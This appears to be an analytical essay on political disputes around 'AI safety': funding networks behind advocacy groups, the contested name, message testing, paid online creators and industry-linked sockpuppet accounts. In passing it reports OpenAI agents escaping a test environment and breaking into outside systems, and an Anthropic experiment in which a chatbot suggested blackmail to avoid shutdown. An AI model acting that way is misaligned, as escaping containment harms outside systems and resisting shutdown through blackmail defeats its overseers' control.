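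The same thing could happen under the bill on children's chatbots, even with an honest preamble. Suppose the new regulator receives $10 million a year and spends $9 million on advanced models. The parents who campaigned for the law knew about both purposes but never agreed to that split. If the bill doesn't specify how to divide the money, whoever chooses the regulator's director will decide.

Many people who fear AI don't reason the way Loi and colleagues describe. Someone who thinks AI could kill her own children needs no calculation about distant generations, and she can regard a present harm as comparably important. But this only partly answers the objection, because a regulator who makes no such calculation and simply finds advanced AI more interesting could spend the money the same way.

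Stix and Maas offer a better reply. They accept that a vague agreement, such as one that developers should be "responsible", can hide tensions without achieving anything, and they want the parties to agree on something as definite as a certification scheme with named tests. A legislature could apply that advice to spending by fixing a minimum share for children's safety, or by making the regulator publish what it spends on each harm. Such rules can't settle every later choice, and Stix and Maas admit that the parties may discover a disagreement they had not foreseen and will eventually need to have the argument they postponed. Still, a budget the legislature has debated addresses much of the complaint, because Loi and colleagues want democratic institutions to set the priorities.

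### The dispute over the name "AI safety"

The opposite complaint is that the people who fear extinction are the victims. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in *Palladium* magazine, writes that they first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", but that groups with "concerns smaller than human extinction", such as misinformation and bias, took over the name to borrow its intellectual authority. The original group moved to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. Yudkowsky proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which nobody else was likely to want, but it did not catch on with his own side either.

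According to a commenter in an online discussion, Yudkowsky himself complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had "derailed AGI notkilleveryoneism". Another participant defended him, arguing that halting the development of superintelligence would also prevent or delay many smaller harms, whereas correcting a racist model does nothing to prevent extinction and may use up money and talent. The defender also regretted that such remarks make Yudkowsky sound as if he didn't care about racism or unemployment, and wanted people on his side to tell the public that those things matter too.

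Landau-Taylor thinks the movement has sped up the technology it fears, so he has no obvious reason to flatter it with this story. But he doesn't name a group that adopted the word for its prestige, and the word never belonged to the movement. Engineers had worked on the safety of aircraft and other machines long before. Amodei and colleagues mention a proposal, already more than 20 years old in 2016, to build into software Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. They themselves helped broaden the term when they used "AI safety" for a robot that breaks vases.

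Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find that people in the two fields told each other to be quiet about equally often. He found instead that such demands came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. People in AI safety seldom objected to the other field's work, and Yudkowsky's occasional remarks were among the few exceptions Häggström could find. This is his impression from reading and conversations, and he is a mathematician who works mainly on the safety side and is open about his sympathies. If he is right, few existential-risk advocates share Yudkowsky's resentment.

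Research papers show little sign of a takeover either. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by the terms they used. About 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms and 9 per cent used both. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. If people with smaller concerns had absorbed safety research, the two fields should be harder to tell apart. The sorting is crude, since the researchers chose the terms by hand, and half of the people in that network had used both kinds of term. The study also can't show what happened to the name in politics, where Landau-Taylor's story mostly takes place.

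Both complaints could be true, because they concern different people. Some campaigners on bias may have liked the authority of the word "safety", and some existential-risk groups may have found its wider meaning convenient afterwards. But the complaints can't both explain why the same item is on a list. If campaigners against deepfakes insisted on adding deepfakes to a safety bill, existential-risk advocates didn't put them there as a cover. An investigator who suspects a cover should find out who asked for each item.

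The story of the lost name counts slightly against a deliberate cover. People who wanted to hide behind a broad name would have been glad to see it grow broader, but Landau-Taylor describes them giving it up for narrower ones. Others, including the Center for AI Safety, kept the name, and they can't assume that everyone knows what they mean by it. Häggström recalls that Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, thought until 2022 that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same. Only months after learning the difference, he gave a talk on AI safety and was working on it at OpenAI. A state legislator could easily make the same mistake, so a group that asks for her vote on "AI safety" should tell her which dangers it means.

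## What funding links and strategy documents show

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several writers tried to explain the sudden calls for slower AI development by tracing the people and money behind them. They found many real connections but inferred far more about motives than those connections could support.

### Tracing the network

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. Its timeline began in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced bills. By the end of the month, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking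 the government to slow the automation of AI development. In August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models, published a 91-page investigation of the breach. Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay followed in September.

The Review looked for ties to effective altruism among the people involved in each event. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders had opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 and spoken at a conference in 2016. The same person later worked for a charity that received $17.9 million from the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. The Review also reported whom Redwood's founder used to date.

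An investigator could find ties like these almost anywhere in AI safety, because the same donors have funded much of the field. If nine in ten experienced researchers had a forum account, a past employer or a grant connecting them to effective altruism, there would be a 73 per cent chance that three picked at random all had a connection, whether or not the three had coordinated. A forum account doesn't show agreement either, since Kyle Bogosian used the same forum to argue against FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons.

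"Premeditated" is also the wrong word for a series of events that began with a security breach, since the Review doesn't suggest that advocates arranged the breach. They may well have been ready to use the next incident, as most campaigners are, and the two nonprofits' support for the letter was public. The Review concedes that a slowdown might reduce existential risk, then asks whether AI safety is an instrument to distract people from the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what those are. By the same method, someone could conclude, just as unfairly, that the Review's reporters were protecting the investments of its co-founder, the technology investor Peter Thiel.

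The Substack newsletter DataRepublican explained the reasoning behind its own map of the network the night before publishing it. The argument was mostly philosophical. Like Loi and colleagues, the newsletter objected to calculations in which a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else, and it inferred that effective altruists may feel obliged to stop AI "by any means necessary". Someone who believed that might pretend to care about deepfakes, but this argument relies on inferring people's motives from their movement's doctrine, which the Supreme Court warned against in Muhammad Ali's case.

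The doctrine also fits Jaan Tallinn badly. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main donors, doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. In a 2011 telephone call, the transcript of which Coefficient Giving has published, he put the probability of dying in a catastrophe caused by AI in double figures, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an Estonian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile. Other members of the movement may reason differently again. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, and that people at its New York conference in October rejected the idea that it was monolithic. Their denial is weak evidence, because they would probably make it even if the movement were monolithic, but critics who attribute a single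 motive to all of them still have to provide evidence for it.

### Who runs the Future of Life Institute

The Review says Tallinn founded and leads both FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. This matters to its argument because both have funded Encode AI, so one man would be responsible for two of Encode's funders.

The claim is wrong about the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tallinn co-founded it, as SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* confirms, but its *Our people* page lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Max Tegmark as chair. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the charity's tax filings, names Tegmark as president in every year from 2014 to 2024. Tallinn appears as an unpaid director in every year except 2020, when only three officers are listed. The Review is closer to the truth about the Survival and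 Flourishing Fund, which Amuse on X calls a philanthropic vehicle associated with Tallinn.

Tallinn does have influence at FLI. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that he has donated in the past and votes as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. It also states that FLI refuses money from Anthropic and every other company trying to build AGI. But Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and ERR News' *WSJ* reports that he could make billions when the company sells shares to the public. *Finances* doesn't mention that investment. Knowing about it would be more useful for judging FLI's independence from Anthropic than most of what the Review uncovered.

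### Following the money

If effective altruists would use any means, they should have spent heavily wherever a near-term campaign might help. The published totals are too crude to show whether they did. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies groups that warn of AI catastrophe, estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). The donors included Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. David Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI.

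The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gave a much larger figure. It claimed that a network of donors centred on Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, according to a *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The *Post* presented this as evidence of how much "doomers" spend. Coefficient Giving also funds a lot of work on global health and farm animals, which probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

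FLI's records are more precise but easy to misread. In 2021, when Buterin made an enormous gift, FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions. It then lost $213.6 million over two years on sales of assets, presumably largely the cryptocurrency he had donated. The table gives later figures in millions of dollars, taken from FLI's tax filings, its *Financial Statements* for 2025, the *2024 FLI Audited Financials* and its audited 2023 statement.

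| Year | Income | Spending | Part of spending that went on grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −85.6 | 379.0 | 372.7 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 9.9 (9.2 in the next year's accounts) |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 26.7 |

FLI's income was negative in 2022 because of losses on its assets, and it gave away most of what it owned that year. By 2025, 99 per cent of its income came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, which has Aguirre on its board. FLI says on its web page that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending in 2025, but doesn't name Lightcone. FLI apparently regards Lightcone's money as its own reserve. Anyone who adds up the gifts and grants of all these organisations could therefore count the same dollars several times as they move between them.

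Kindora, a company that summarises charities' filings, lists FLI grants of just over $25 million to establish another related organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, and $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It appears to date both to 2025, but together they exceed the total that FLI's auditors recorded for that year, so at least one date must be wrong. Even so, much of FLI's apparent support for other groups seems to have gone to a related organisation.

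None of this shows how much FLI spends on near-term harms, because its accounts divide spending by type rather than by cause. For 2025 they list, for example, $5.8 million for marketing and $5.0 million for payroll. FLI's programme of religious grants, which covered extinction as well as loneliness and labour, was worth up to $1.5 million, about 3 per cent of its 2025 spending.

Coefficient Giving's older records, from when it was called Open Philanthropy, are clearer about the purpose of its grants. They list general-support grants to FLI of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* describes another $100,000 grant in March 2016. All five are labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks", so the donor did not hide why it was giving. But FLI could spend general support on anything, including its campaign against autonomous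 weapons. The five grants total $726,000, about 0.1% of the contributions FLI reported in 2021 alone.

Tallinn's own list of donations shows about $170 million for AI safety, according to ERR. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site whose figures need checking, says that 86 per cent of the $51 million he gave in 2024 went to AI safety, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $34.33 million in 2025. Amuse on X picked out three recipients from the Fund's 2025 recommendations: the AI Futures Project (over $2 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.635 million) and Encode ($516,000). Encode, which has campaigned to protect state laws on deepfakes and children, would have received 1.5 per cent of the Fund's money that year. That grant was not necessarily for near-term work, since Encode also sponsored California's law on catastrophic risk.

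On these figures, the donors mostly funded work on existential risk and openly labelled it as such, though "AI safety" is broad enough to include some near-term work. A critic could fairly conclude that near-term harms were not their priority. There is less support for the claim that they were running a large near-term campaign as a front, because little of the money can be traced to one.

Left-wing critics object to where the money goes for a different reason. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that a movement that claims to care about distant strangers increasingly gives to other effective altruists. If so, people harmed by deepfakes have reason to feel neglected, but the complaint fits poorly with the theory that the movement is taking over their cause by funding it.

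### What a shared funder can show

Two groups with the same donor probably share some priorities, and both may fear losing the donor's support. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI breach, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. Nonprofits that criticise those companies may therefore depend on donors who grow richer when the companies do well, which might make the criticism milder.

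itbb, in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, examines a clear example. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. itbb points out that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests that its ratings are not simply friendly, and concludes that "The arrangement is the problem, not the output." That seems right. A conflict of interest is a reason for disclosure even if nobody has acted on it.

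A grant does not show why a group chose a particular campaign. A donor may give to a group because it already agrees with him, or the group may change its views to please him, and the payment looks the same in both cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside recommenders, which makes it less likely that donors closely direct the groups they fund. The blogger thezvi (2025), who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had so little time that he had to rely on rough judgements. Such a recommender could easily support Encode for its work on frontier AI without having an opinion about its deepfake campaign.

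Other evidence could show a hidden reason. Encode might have told a donor in its application that deepfakes were only a route to a regulator for superintelligence, or a donor might have made a grant conditional on such a campaign. An investigator could compare Encode's positions before and after the money arrived, and check whether the parents' groups that opposed pre-emption alongside it had the same donors. If groups that received nothing from Tallinn or Moskovitz took the same position, the donors' money isn't needed to explain Encode's.

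Explaining his giving in a statement quoted by ERR News, Tallinn said that people "are racing to build a technology that could end humanity". Friends told the *Journal* that he invested in Anthropic because someone less worried about safety might otherwise have taken his place, and that he uses his returns to fund nonprofits. This reasoning is convenient for a man who stands to make billions, but he may still believe it sincerely.

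### Testing which reasons persuade people

Existential-risk groups study how to persuade people, and some publish what they learn. The Seismic Foundation, whose staff come from marketing, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. An unscrupulous group could respond by feigning concern about job losses and relationships to win support for its work on existential risk.

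But a message test can only rank reasons by how well they persuade an audience, and can't show which reason moved the group that commissioned it. Suppose a group wants companies to test chatbots before release, and believes this would both protect teenagers and reduce the risk of catastrophe. It tries two leaflets, finds that parents respond better to the one about teenagers, and prints 50,000 copies. This is ordinary marketing, since the group believes both reasons and has chosen the more persuasive one. If a parent asks whether the group has other aims and a volunteer says no, the group has hidden one. It has also misled people if it writes in the leaflet that "we started this campaign because of our children" when the founders started it because of superintelligence. Investigators should therefore look for instructions to staff about what to deny, and for claims in the leaflets about the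 group's own motives.

The bluntest published strategy comes from AIGSI × AISGF, two linked organisations that use targeted advertisements and a chatbot for what they call "automated x-risk-pilling". They record which arguments work best on which demographic groups, and offer communications advice to allies such as the Center for AI Safety. The chatbot's message is that AI might literally kill everyone, so the organisations are open about the motive that critics accuse advocates of hiding, although their phrase will sound sinister to anyone who distrusts the movement. They report that users moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind" on a scale from 0 to 10. That is weak evidence of lasting persuasion, because people who click on an advertisement and then rate a chatbot are probably not typical, and it is easy to say that you have changed your mind.

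FLI also polled Americans on its main message and released the results alongside its October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. About 64 per cent said that nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, according to Bug's *Stotine javnih osoba potpisale javni poziv na zabranu razvoja superinteligencije*, a Croatian report. A campaigning group's own poll deserves some caution, but David Shor, a Democratic pollster, got a similar result after Coxon's resignation. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that 64 per cent of voters in Shor's poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected widespread job losses.

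Job losses were still an easier subject than extinction, but by the autumn of 2026 advocates had much less reason to conceal their fear of extinction. AI as a whole still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. Advocates had more reason to talk about other things in earlier years, so older private documents would be a better place to look for concealment. Published strategies are a biased sample because a group would not publish a plan to deceive parents.

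### Paying online creators

ControlAI, the British group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, drew few viewers to its own YouTube channel. The Inquirer reports that the channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator received 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* received 1.8 million. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told the newspaper that creators help to close a "massive awareness gap with the public".

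One of the titles was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which made ControlAI's fear plain instead of disguising it as a worry about jobs. But viewers also need to know who paid, particularly when the presenter doesn't share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but wanted his audience to hear a range of opinions. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. The sponsorship of his episode is public, and ControlAI discussed its method openly with a reporter, but neither fact shows whether every creator it paid told viewers. Checking would mean watching the videos for a spoken or written notice, because one that viewers have to search for in the description barely informs them.

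Programmes that pay for near-term material raise a harder problem. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation or catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok mainly about AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70 per cent women and includes many people of African descent. She told the Inquirer that these viewers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. Her interest in jobs may be sincere, whatever her hosts wanted from the programme. But a follower who sees a video about layoffs can't tell that it counted towards a fellowship whose closing event discussed how to warn people about extinction. Oganah could make this clear by mentioning the fellowship in the video.

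FLI runs a larger scheme, a digital media accelerator that has funded 30 projects. The application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. At that rate the accelerator would cost $1.2 million a year, roughly a fifth of what FLI spent on marketing in 2025.

Exaggeration is probably a greater danger than concealment in this work. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video failed at first. He then found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video received 10 million views. If the paper supports the word "murder", both titles were accurate and he chose the more persuasive one. However sincerely Spartz fears AI, a viewer could still wrongly conclude that a chatbot had tried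 to kill a real person.

### Who promoted the backlash

Tyler Johnston did the same kind of investigation of the accusers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets. He identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connecting AI safety with the "woke left". All nine had been around for a long time and surged just after Coxon resigned.

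Johnston concludes that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives generated and amplified much of the backlash. He names the committee network Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund such groups. He concedes that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few critics on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype.

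Johnston has an interest in discrediting AI companies' defenders because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the companies and campaigns for them to keep their safety promises. His evidence has the same weaknesses as the Stanford Review's. A surge after a famous resignation could be coordinated or could be hundreds of people reacting to the same news. And because he selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, his sample can't show how common industry ties were among everyone who doubted Coxon.

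Suppose, for example, that 1,000 accounts criticise the advocates. The 100 with industry ties post 50 times each, and the other 900 post five times each. The industry-linked accounts would then write 5,000 of the 9,500 posts, or 53 per cent, although nine critics in ten had no connection to the industry. Johnston could therefore be right about who wrote most of the criticism even if most of the critics were independent. A fairer study would take a random sample of hostile and friendly posts about Coxon and have people who did not know the study's purpose check both sides for financial ties.

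Industry ties don't make the critics insincere, either. An investor may honestly believe that regulation would let a few large companies control the industry, just as Tallinn may believe that his investment makes AI safer. Readers mainly need to know about the tie, so anonymous accounts are more troubling than a venture capitalist posting under his own name.

Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link several such accounts to Leading the Future's network. One, called "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI, a group tied to the network, filed incorporation papers in July 2025. It posted generic jokes until October, then turned to AI around the time the group began campaigning publicly. On the same day, an account in the name of "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI, also began posting about the technology,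 and the two accounts argued with each other. The timing is suggestive, but it can't prove who controlled the accounts, just as the timing of reposts can't prove that someone directed Coxon. Payment records or account logins could prove who did. If they confirmed the link, an industry group would have invented a foolish opponent to argue with, a plainer deception than anything the Review or DataRepublican found among the advocates.
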